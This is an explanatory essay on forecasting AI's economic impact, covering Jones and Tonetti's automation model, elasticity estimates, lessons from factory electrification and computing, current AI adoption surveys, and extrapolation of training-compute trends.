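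If two industries are the same size, and productivity grows 10% a year (compounded continuously) in the first and not at all in the second, average growth starts at 5%. After 20 years the first industry is 7.4 times as productive, so its prices relative to the second industry's have fallen to 1/7.4 of their starting level. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, customers buy √7.4 = 2.7 times as much from it, relative to the second industry, as they did at the start. They therefore spend 2.7 ÷ 7.4 = 37% as much on the first industry as on the second. The first industry's share of spending has fallen from 50% to 27%, which lowers average growth from 5% to 2.7%, even though its productivity still grows 10% a year.

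A forecaster who kept the original spending shares for all 20 years would expect output to grow 2.7-fold, but it would grow only 2.1-fold. Over ten years the error is smaller, since growth averages 4.4% a year instead of the forecast 5%. The OECD's industry model already allows for the shift in spending shares.

Computers are a real example. Jones notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. The share fell because computers got cheaper faster than firms found new uses for them.

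Growth doesn't have to slow in this way if machines keep taking over new tasks. In the two-industry example, automating part of the second industry would let it improve quickly too. Jones and Tonetti try to measure how often this has happened.

### How Jones and Tonetti measure past automation

They studied US private business and agriculture since 1950, and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950, such as attaching tires, and then asked how far machines had taken over each task by each decade.

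Averaging the answers puts the automated share of tasks in private business at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2%.

The next steps use ordinary productivity data to work out how much faster machines improved than people. For private business at σ = 0.3:

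1. Labor's contribution to output grew by 2.3% a year per hour worked, after adjusting for changes in labor's share of income.
2. Automation lets the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises their contribution by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. That is 1.7 ÷ 0.7 = 2.4% a year.
3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves −0.1% a year for people getting better at individual tasks and for all other sources of productivity growth.
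4. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2% a year, so better machines must have supplied the other 1.3 points. Capital earned 35% of income, so machines improved about 1.3 ÷ 0.35 = 3.7 points a year faster than people, or 3.6 with unrounded figures.

Two points make the result for people less surprising. Jones and Tonetti point out that a college graduate today probably isn't much better at writing essays without a computer than one in 1950 was. The productivity data already adjust for longer schooling.

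In the computer industry, machines improved 9.5 points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti treat all these gaps as minimums because they assume firms tend to start by automating the tasks that use the most labor. If firms started with small, easy tasks instead, the true gaps could be smaller.

How much past growth came from automation depends on what counts as automation. The switch from a worker to a machine adds nothing by itself, so Jones and Tonetti also count the machine's later improvement. They calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but the Baumol effect would have reduced those tasks' share of spending to almost nothing.

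If automation had stopped in 1987, motor vehicles would have lost 57% of their growth by 2017, retail and software 50%, and computers 20%. These shares are smaller partly because the losses had less time to build up. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti, in a February 2026 talk, credited automation with around half of past growth.

The 87% is sensitive to both σ and the automation rate. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.5 it rises to 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen without new automation. The automation rate matters more. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear.

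In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in the results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. This would be useful, but a model can give consistent answers that are wrong. A better test would be to have historians or industry engineers check the ratings for one or two industries.

### Two projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of that output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They built the model from industry data, but the projection is a trend extrapolation because its pace of growth depends on how fast machines improved in the past.

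In their slower case, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, according to the March 2026 version of the paper. In the newer numbers from Jones's May 2026 slides, income is 4% higher in 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 15% higher in 2060. Since the simulation starts in 2020, the 4% gain by 2040 is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

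AI's full contribution in this case would be larger than 0.2 points, because that figure is measured against growth staying at 2%, and past growth needed a steady supply of new automation. Jones observes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. He suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next to do so. AI could therefore add a lot compared with a future in which automation stopped, even if growth stayed close to 2%.

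Jones calls the fastest case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In this case, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 7.3% a year by 2030 and 13% by 2040, about 5 and 11 percentage points above normal. The March version had growth rates of 6.1% and 9.6% for those years. In that version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

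The dates in this case shouldn't be read as a forecast, because it starts with growth of 4.7% in 2020, faster than the US economy has grown on average since then. Machines outside the computer industry would first have to start improving as fast as those inside it, so the dates would be later by however long that takes.

The results also changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and that income would be 19% higher in 2060 in the slower case. In March, they lowered these estimates to 3 points and 13%. These changes are small compared with the gap between the slower and fastest cases, which differ mainly in how quickly machines improve.

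### Estimates of σ

No one has measured σ between all the tasks in an economy. Researchers usually estimate how easily firms replace labor with capital, which isn't the same thing. Jones and Tonetti list three sources:

| Source | Elasticity between capital and labor |
|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues (2022), a review of many studies | 0.3 on average |
| Oberfield and Raval (2021) | 0.5 to 0.7 |
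| Young (2025) | 0.4 to 0.5 |

Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these estimates. When wages rise, firms can buy more machines for the tasks that machines already do, or automate new tasks. The estimates combine both responses, while σ covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore chose 0.3. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, a later draft uses 0.2.

A higher σ greatly increases the gain in the biggest scenarios. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and becomes unlimited while other inputs stay fixed, output rises by 14% at σ = 0.25, 50% at σ = 0.5 and 238% at σ = 0.75. Evidence that σ is below 1 therefore isn't enough to show that the gain is small.

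σ may also rise over time, because firms can redesign work to avoid a slow task. Sorting machines couldn't get letters to people any faster than the mail carrier could walk, but email made the walk unnecessary for many messages. Estimates from a few years of data will miss changes like that.

The falling income share of computers is some evidence against a high long-run σ, because firms had decades to redesign their work around cheap computing. That could still change with AI. If AI raises computers' share of income, the reason could be a higher σ, or it could be that computers are taking over tasks they couldn't do before. To tell these apart, a forecaster would need data on which tasks had moved from people to computers.

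### If AI reaches the remaining tasks quickly

Bayesian Investor objects that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. The blog's author expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers by around 2030 and the economy to grow at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks AI has broken the old trend because what a model learns on one task now helps it with others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this.

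Their own model can be used to check how fast automation would have to be. If capital's share of income stays stable, then

growth in income per person ≈ improvement in people's own work + other productivity growth + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

For machines to take over nine-tenths of the remaining human tasks within ten years, the automation rate would have to be about 23% a year, more than five times the computer industry's past rate and almost 14 times the rate for private business. At σ = 0.3, this automation alone would produce growth of 0.23 ÷ 0.7 = 33% a year, and at σ = 0.2 it would produce 29%. The 30% forecast therefore fits the model if automation is that fast, even when slow tasks strongly hold back the total.

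But firms would also have to build the machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output and that its capital is worth 2.5 times a year's output. Investment therefore adds 8% to the capital stock each year, before subtracting equipment that wears out. Growth of 30% would need far more investment, or machines that get better and cheaper much faster than they do now.

Other weak links would remain even if robots could do all human work. Conversable Economist mentions land, natural resources, and organizational and political change, and Bayesian Investor expects limits after 2030, especially energy. The formula for combining tasks also applies to these limits, so σ would still matter, though the slowest input might no longer be labor.

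The main disagreement is therefore about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, and when firms will use them. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep doing some tasks, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or teaching kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth.

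Progress since 2023 favors Bayesian Investor's view on cognitive tasks, especially programming, but the evidence is much weaker for physical work. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of how long the last steps can take. A robot car won a US government desert race in 2005, and more than twenty years later most cars still need drivers. He also notes that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists still have plenty to do when a tool reads scans, because reading scans is only part of their job.

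### What a better model might include

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation but suggests several changes to the part that projects growth. In their model, research adds to a single stock of ideas, which improves machines across all tasks. Coey expects companies to direct research at bottlenecks instead, where an improvement would be worth most. If nurses become the scarcest part of health care, the reward for inventing something that saves their time goes up.

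This is a good objection, but companies had the same incentive in the past. Construction has been a costly bottleneck for decades, and its productivity still fell. Directed research would raise growth above the historical trend only if AI makes hard tasks both easier and more profitable to automate.

Coey also notes that the model doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI systems that speed up their own improvement. It doesn't allow for AI making research itself more efficient either, for example by helping scientists combine earlier work. He suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti could treat digital workers as a kind of capital, so adding them would change the forecast only if companies could expand or improve them faster than other machines.

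He also suggests letting people and machines work together on the same task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine either replaces a worker on a task or doesn't help with it at all. But an electrician who uses AI to find a fault works faster on a task that still needs an electrician. If this is common, AI can strengthen weak links long before it replaces the people who do those tasks. The trials of AI tools in customer service and programming suggest that AI already helps office workers in this way.

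Coey concedes that extensions are easier to suggest than to build, but other economists have built some. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that improve each other's tools, while higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

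*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve with the data they collect. When tasks are complements, capital's share of income rises because automation keeps spreading to new tasks, which outweighs the Baumol effect. The share would fall if machines only got better at the tasks they already did.

Removing weak links from a model doesn't guarantee fast growth either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) sets the elasticity between research tasks at 1, so no research task is a weak link in the sense used here. AI helps firms combine ideas from distant fields, but it helps their competitors too. An invention then earns money for less time before a better one replaces it, and firms may choose safer, smaller improvements. In some simulations, the growth of knowledge eventually slows as a result.

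Jones and Tonetti find a slow acceleration and Davidson and colleagues find six years partly because they extrapolate different trends. Jones and Tonetti use the past rate at which machines took over tasks, which reflects the years firms spent adopting those machines. Davidson and colleagues base their simulation on trends in AI progress, which can run well ahead of what firms use.

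## Setting the pace of adoption from electricity and computing

The bottom-up formula gives the total gain once people use AI wherever it is profitable. To turn that total into yearly figures, a forecaster has to estimate how quickly use will spread, usually from the history of earlier technologies. Electric motors took about 45 years after their first use in a factory to supply three-quarters of American factory power. If AI spreads that slowly, a forecast for the next ten years should include only a fraction of the eventual gain.

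### From a total gain to yearly figures

Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while few people use the technology, fastest when about half of the eventual users have it, and slowly again as the last ones join. The most common formula is the logistic curve:

adoption in year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The ceiling is the share that eventually adopts, m is the year when adoption gets halfway there, and k sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4 ÷ k years. In the middle of the curve, adoption rises by k ÷ 4 of the ceiling per year. Together these give a shortcut:

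gain in the peak year ≈ 1.1 × total gain ÷ years from 10% to 90%

The table applies the formula to the 6.8% TFP gain from Aghion and Bunel's task calculation, starting when adoption is at 10%:

| | 10% to 90% in ten years | 10% to 90% in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption after five years | 50% | 19% |
| Adoption after ten years | 90% | 32% |
| Gain over the first ten years | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| Average gain per year | 0.54 points | 0.15 points |
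| Gain in the peak year | 0.75 points | 0.25 points |

Even the fast curve gives a lower average than Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year, because a tenth of the gain comes before the ten years start and another tenth after they end.

Two observations are enough to estimate the speed if the ceiling is known. The log-odds of a share are the natural logarithm of share ÷ (1 − share), with the share expressed as a fraction of the ceiling. Then

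k = (later log-odds − earlier log-odds) ÷ years between them

The hardest part of projecting adoption is estimating the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt. Suppose adoption rises from 5% to 10% in two years. Ten years later, it reaches 82% if the ceiling is 100%, but just under 20% if the ceiling is 20%. The early data fit both curves equally well, so the ceiling has to be estimated from other evidence, such as exposure ratings.

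### How electricity spread through factories

The best-known parallel for AI is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers hadn't yet raised productivity. (A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity.)

In the 1880s, a factory usually ran on one large steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, while leather belts carried the power to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

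Factories then switched to electric motors in three stages:

1. Line shaft drive. From about 1883, some factories put a motor in place of the steam engine and left the shafts, belts and machines where they were. In textile mills, one large motor could drive more than a thousand looms.
2. Group drive. In the 1890s, factories began giving each department its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors in about 40 workshops. A department could now shut down without stopping the others.
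3. Unit drive. Each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could move materials overhead. A few factories did this before 1900, but some engineers were still defending group drive in 1926.

The table combines Devine's figures with the 1919 share of power from David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*:

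| Year | Electric share of US factory power | Yearly growth in output per hour, previous ten years | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 1.4% | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 1.1% | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% | 75 |

Growth in output per hour didn't pick up while electric motors went from almost nothing to half of factory power, but over the next ten years it was about five times as fast. A logistic curve fitted to the motors' shares in 1909 and 1929 takes 37 years to go from 10% to 90%. Replacing the 1909 share with 5% in 1899 shortens this to 31 years, so the thirty-year column in the first table roughly matches the pace at which factories adopted electricity.

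Cheaper power can't explain the surge. Devine puts the cost of driving machinery at closer to 5% than 10% of a factory's total costs, and group drive typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. A bottom-up forecaster in 1900 who multiplied 5% by 25% would have predicted a gain of about 1%. But in 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarized reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those manufacturers were probably among the most successful, but even a tenth of their gain would exceed the forecast. Bottom-up forecasts of AI could also be too low, because they include time saved on today's tasks but not what firms might gain by rearranging the work.

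Factories took so long to rearrange their work mainly because their old equipment still worked. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay about David's research, quotes his argument that replacing a serviceable plant was unprofitable. Electricity from central power stations was also expensive until prices fell substantially after 1914. In the 1920s, good conditions for investment led firms to build new plants, which they could design for unit drive from the start.

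*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses records of individual North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that didn't, and their extra machinery and energy explain little of the difference. Steam-powered factories switched more readily than water-powered ones, which Damron attributes to money already sunk in the old equipment. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could borrow more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made factories more likely to switch, but only within 30 km.

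### How much of the surge came from electricity

Total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing rose by 76% between 1919 and 1929, compared with 22% for the whole private economy. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause rather than many separate inventions. They name two such causes, electrification and a change in the labor market. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to other prices within about ten years. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

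According to Damron, earlier studies credit electricity with a quarter to half of the decade's TFP growth in manufacturing. That growth was 76%, or 5.8% a year, so electricity would have contributed about 1.5 to 2.9 points a year within manufacturing. If manufacturing made up a quarter of the economy, electricity added 0.4 to 0.7 points a year to national TFP growth. Electricity's best decade in factories therefore had about the same effect as the upper half of the OECD's 2024 forecast for AI.

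Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute the view that electricity was slow to raise productivity. They compared energy-intensive industries with less energy-intensive ones in US counties near to and far from early hydroelectric plants. Within 70 km of a plant, energy-intensive industries were already making larger productivity gains by 1900. By 1920, their productivity had grown about 10% more, relative to less energy-intensive industries, than it had elsewhere. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the usual long delay. On this account, national gains came late because most factories couldn't get cheap electricity, while factories with access to it reorganized within about ten years.

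This is better evidence than the national figures, since it separates electricity from everything else that changed in the 1920s. It measures only relative gains, though, so it can't show how much electricity added to the whole economy.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from electricity. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the link between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration*, which covers four of the same countries, found that labor productivity growth sped up in all of them except Germany, and that the speed-up was associated with the spread of electricity. Since Germany adopted electricity without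 a productivity surge even in this more favorable study, a forecaster shouldn't treat a surge from AI as certain.

### Computers and steam

By the late 1980s American offices were full of computers, but productivity growth was still slow. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's article, begins its account of this puzzle with the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The surge in productivity growth came later, from about 1995 to 2004.

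Companies that made computers, chips and telecoms equipment produced part of the productivity gain from computing, because each generation of their products was much better than the last. Much of the rest came from industries that used computers heavily, especially retail, wholesale and finance. Retailers, for example, used computers to track stock and reorder goods automatically, which also meant changing how warehouses and suppliers worked. Construction and many personal services gained little.

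For AI, this suggests that a national adoption curve will hide large differences between industries, and that gains could show up in the companies that make AI and its equipment before most of their customers have changed how they work.

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity spread more broadly than information technology did and came with a weaker early slowdown in productivity. A forecaster who averages the two technologies gets a pace that neither followed.

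Steam spread much more slowly than electricity or computing. Thomas Newcomen built his first engine in 1712, but Ristuccia and Solomou note that in 1870 coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacturing still had two-thirds of Britain's steam power. Steam is a poor guide to AI's pace because engineers needed more than a century to make engines efficient enough for most uses.

### The productivity J-curve

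Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure investment. When a firm buys a machine, the purchase counts as investment and adds to GDP. When its employees spend months redesigning jobs, tidying records and learning new tools, the statistics include their hours but mostly leave out the value of what they build. Measured productivity therefore falls at first. Later, this unmeasured investment raises the firm's output, and the gain appears in the statistics as higher productivity. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

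Suppose a company has 100 employees, and six of them spend three years reorganizing its work around AI:

| | Employees producing | Employees reorganizing | Output | Output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 94 | 6 | 94 | 0.94 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 |

The company lost 18 units of output to get a lasting productivity gain of 10%. An analyst who looked only at the first three years would conclude that AI lowers productivity by 6%, while one who started measuring in year three would find a gain of 17%.

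Across a whole country, unmeasured investment affects measured growth only when its share of GDP changes. If it rises from nothing to 1% of GDP over four years, it lowers measured growth by about 0.25 percentage points a year during that time, enough to hide the entire gain in the OECD's low-adoption scenario. If it then stays at 1% of GDP, it stops lowering measured growth, and the benefits of the earlier investment begin to show.

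The losses that McElheran and colleagues found among manufacturers that had recently adopted industrial AI fit the first part of the J-curve. But a technology that didn't work would also produce a dip. Explaining weak productivity figures with a J-curve therefore requires evidence of the hidden investment, such as surveys of time spent on training and reorganization. Ristuccia and Solomou also point out that not all theories of general purpose technologies predict an early slowdown. In American factories, output per hour kept growing at 1.1% to 1.4% a year before 1919, so electricity at most slowed growth slightly.

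### Aghion and Bunel's comparison with past waves

Aghion and Bunel based their historical estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year on past waves of technology rather than an adoption curve. Dividing the 0.68 points from their task formula by 0.6 converts it to labor productivity and gives about 1.1 points, so the two estimates are closer than they appear in the published figures.

The historical figures depend on which years they use for comparison:

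| | Growth before | Growth during | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) |
| Information technology, US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) |

Aghion and Bunel subtract growth before each wave from growth during it. Subtracting growth after the wave instead would give 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Neither calculation shows how fast productivity would have grown without the new technology, which is what a forecaster needs. Baily and colleagues argue that today's growth trend still includes fading gains from older information technology. AI must replace those gains before it can raise growth above the trend.

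The European figure may also overstate electricity's effect. Ristuccia and Solomou found that in the early 1920s factories in the other four countries used about as much electricity per worker as American factories had around 1907. By the mid-1930s they had reached the American level of 1920. American factories hadn't yet had their productivity surge in 1920, so either European factories benefited at a much earlier stage of electrification, or a large part of the 1.3 points came from something else, such as recovery from the First World War. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914 to 1920 for this reason, but the recovery probably continued after 1920. The 0.8 from information technology is therefore the safer of their two figures.

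Their timing is less convincing than their range. They note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, and conclude that AI's gains should arrive in the next few years. Counting from 2012, when the program AlexNet won an image recognition contest and set off the current wave of research, gives 2042, and counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2052. Since no start date is clearly right, data on how many people use AI are a better guide than its age.

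### How much people use AI now

In December 2026, Fortune reported Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Employees report more use than businesses do. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), the polling company Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16% used it daily. The two surveys ask different questions, and a share of businesses counts a large firm the same as a small one, even though the large firm employs more people. Some employees also use AI when their employer hasn't adopted it.

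The diffusion share in the bottom-up formula measures work rather than firms or people, so it differs from both figures. A law firm counts as an AI user once it buys its first subscription. If 30 of its 100 lawyers use the tool, each for a tenth of their work, the firm does 3% of its work with AI.

A similar calculation for the whole country shows how much the share of employees who use AI can exceed the share of work done with it. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI daily do 25% of their work with it, and the 37% who use it less often do 2%. Then people do 0.16 × 25% + 0.37 × 2% ≈ 4.7% of all work with AI, although more than half of employees use it. The shares of work are invented, but the large gap is realistic. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also concludes that adoption is growing rapidly while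 most firms use AI little or not at all.

The same gap appeared with electricity. In Damron's records, the share of North Carolina cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. A logistic curve through those points goes from 10% to 90% in about 20 years, while electricity's share of national factory power took 31 to 37 years to make the same rise. Some of the difference comes from comparing one state's industry with the whole country, and some comes from counting a mill as a user of electricity even if it ran mostly on steam. About a quarter of the mills' reports listed more than one source of power.

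AI has spread much faster than electricity did. Four years after ChatGPT's release, a quarter of US businesses use AI. Twenty-two years after the first electric motor in a factory, only 5% of North Carolina's cotton mills used electricity. Counting from ChatGPT's release overstates the speed of AI adoption, since firms used older kinds of machine learning before 2022, but it would still be faster than electricity's with an earlier start date.

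The pace from here matters more for a forecast. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, observed exposure rises from 14% in mid-2026 to 20%, 30% or 50% by 2030. If the ceiling is 55%, GPT-4's highest estimate of feasible work in the 2023 ratings, these scenarios imply that moving from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take about 34, 14 or 5 years, respectively. The slowest scenario is close to the pace of electricity, and the fastest is quicker than any of the technologies compared here. If better models raise the ceiling, the same increase in use covers less of the adoption curve, so the implied pace is slower.

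### Whether AI will spread faster

The simplest reason to expect faster adoption is that most office workers already have the browser they need to use AI, whereas a factory owner in 1905 needed motors, wiring and a power station nearby. Results from Fiszbein and colleagues strengthen this argument by suggesting that the lack of cheap power held factories back more than the difficulty of reorganizing did. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from the data centers AI depends on has driven up the price of memory chips. But a shortage like that raises the cost of AI a little for everyone, while a factory far from a power station often couldn't get cheap electricity at all.

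Bontadini and colleagues make a second argument, about where AI starts. A technology's early contribution to growth depends partly on how large the industry that makes it already is:

contribution to growth ≈ industry's share of GDP × its productivity growth

Software is already about 4% of GDP in some countries. Steam engine production reached that share only in the 1860s, about a century after the period when Bontadini and colleagues start counting. If AI makes software productivity grow 5 percentage points faster, it immediately adds 0.2 points to national growth in those countries. The same improvement in steam engine production when it was, say, 0.1% of GDP would have added 0.005 points.

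The large software industry is a good reason to expect gains before most firms have reorganized, but a weaker reason to expect fast adoption elsewhere, since it doesn't make hospitals or builders change how they work. The Baumol effect could also shrink the industry's contribution to productivity growth, as it did with computers.

AI can also help with its own installation, unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign the factories that used them. AI agents can convert old files, draft training material and write the programs that connect a model to a company's records. How much time this saves depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose an insurer needs six months to build software for handling claims and another 18 to decide who approves payments, change jobs and retrain staff. Even if AI builds the software in a day, the project takes about 18 months instead of 24.

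Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the main argument for expecting slower change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argues that adoption trails invention by decades in uses where mistakes are dangerous.

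But Kapoor and colleagues treat these delays as changeable. They want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulations. Their argument supports a forecast of slow adoption only if institutions stay as they are. A forecaster who uses it should say which delays will remain and why. They don't give an adoption rate, so their argument can't replace an estimate from data.

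Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, thinks the comparison with ordinary technologies holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that automates AI research and so keeps improving itself. Even then, he argues, no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Both sides are probably right about different kinds of work. Someone who drafts reports or writes code can start using AI this week, and the survey figures suggest many already have. Changing who approves an insurance claim or how a hospital schedules its staff takes agreement among many people, much as unit drive required a new factory layout. New firms can skip some of this because they have no old procedures to replace, but they take years to win customers from established firms.

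A forecast can reflect this by using two adoption curves. Suppose half of the 6.8% gain comes from work that people can speed up on their own, where adoption goes from 10% to 90% in ten years, and the other half needs reorganization, where the same rise takes thirty. Over the first ten years, adoption rises by 80 percentage points for the first half and about 22 for the second, so the total gain is 3.4% × 0.80 + 3.4% × 0.22, or about 3.5%. That averages 0.35 points a year, or about 0.41 if reorganization takes twenty years instead of thirty.

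## Extrapolating trends in compute and AI capability

Adoption curves describe how quickly people take up a technology. Trend extrapolation usually starts with how quickly the technology itself is growing or improving. The forecaster picks a series with several years of data and extends it:

future value = current value × (yearly growth factor)^years

If the series doubles every d months, its yearly growth factor is 2^(12/d).

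The result of an extrapolation depends mostly on which series is extended. The table extends four series by ten years. The growth rate for compute comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the task lengths come from METR's tests. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), estimates the spending.

| Series | Recent value | Growth | After ten years at that rate |
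|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | About 5 × 10²⁶ calculations (2025) | 5 times a year | 10 million times as much |
| Length of task that models can finish | About a work week (November 2026) | 10 times a year | 10 billion times as long |
| US spending on AI computing | $219 billion (2025) | 2.4 times a year | 7,000 times as much |
| US GDP per person | About $90,000 (2025) | 2% a year | 1.22 times as much |

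Most of the last column is absurd. Ten billion work weeks, for example, is about 200 million years of work, longer than any project takes. But even over shorter periods, the four series imply very different economies. If GDP per person keeps growing at 2%, AI adds nothing to the usual trend. If spending on AI computing keeps growing at its current rate, it will pass today's US GDP (about $30 trillion) in 2031. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at its current rate, AI will be able to finish a year-long software project by mid-2028. Training compute has no economic meaning without a link to work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) makes that link with an experiment and projects a 20% productivity gain over ten years, or about 1.8% a year.

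### Training compute and better algorithms

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four to six times. Extrapolated over ten years, that range widens to between 1 million and 60 million times as much compute.

Companies get most of this growth by spending more. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year, which together give 5.2, close to the fivefold total. If a training run cost $1 billion today, a run five years from now would cost $525 billion at this rate, almost 2% of US GDP. Investors would pay for that only if they expected AI to earn it back, so the compute trend depends on the economic effects it helps predict.

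Limits on the length of training runs may slow the growth of compute before limits on funding do. Part of the growth came from longer runs, which Epoch AI estimates have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. Runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, since a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of 5.

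Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year. If the computing power used for the largest training run grew fivefold each year and runs didn't last longer, the share of new chips needed would double every year. A share of 2% today would become 64% in five years.

Power and construction set a similar limit. A data center that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known data center has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, AI chips introduced in 2022. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, so the computing power of the largest site is growing a little over twofold a year. Companies can train one model across several sites, though, and Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030.

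For a ten-year forecast, it seems more reasonable to assume that compute grows fivefold a year until 2030 and more slowly afterwards than to assume fivefold growth throughout. Four years of growth at 5 times a year and six at 2.5 times would give about 150,000 times as much compute, compared with about 10 million times if fivefold growth lasted all ten years.

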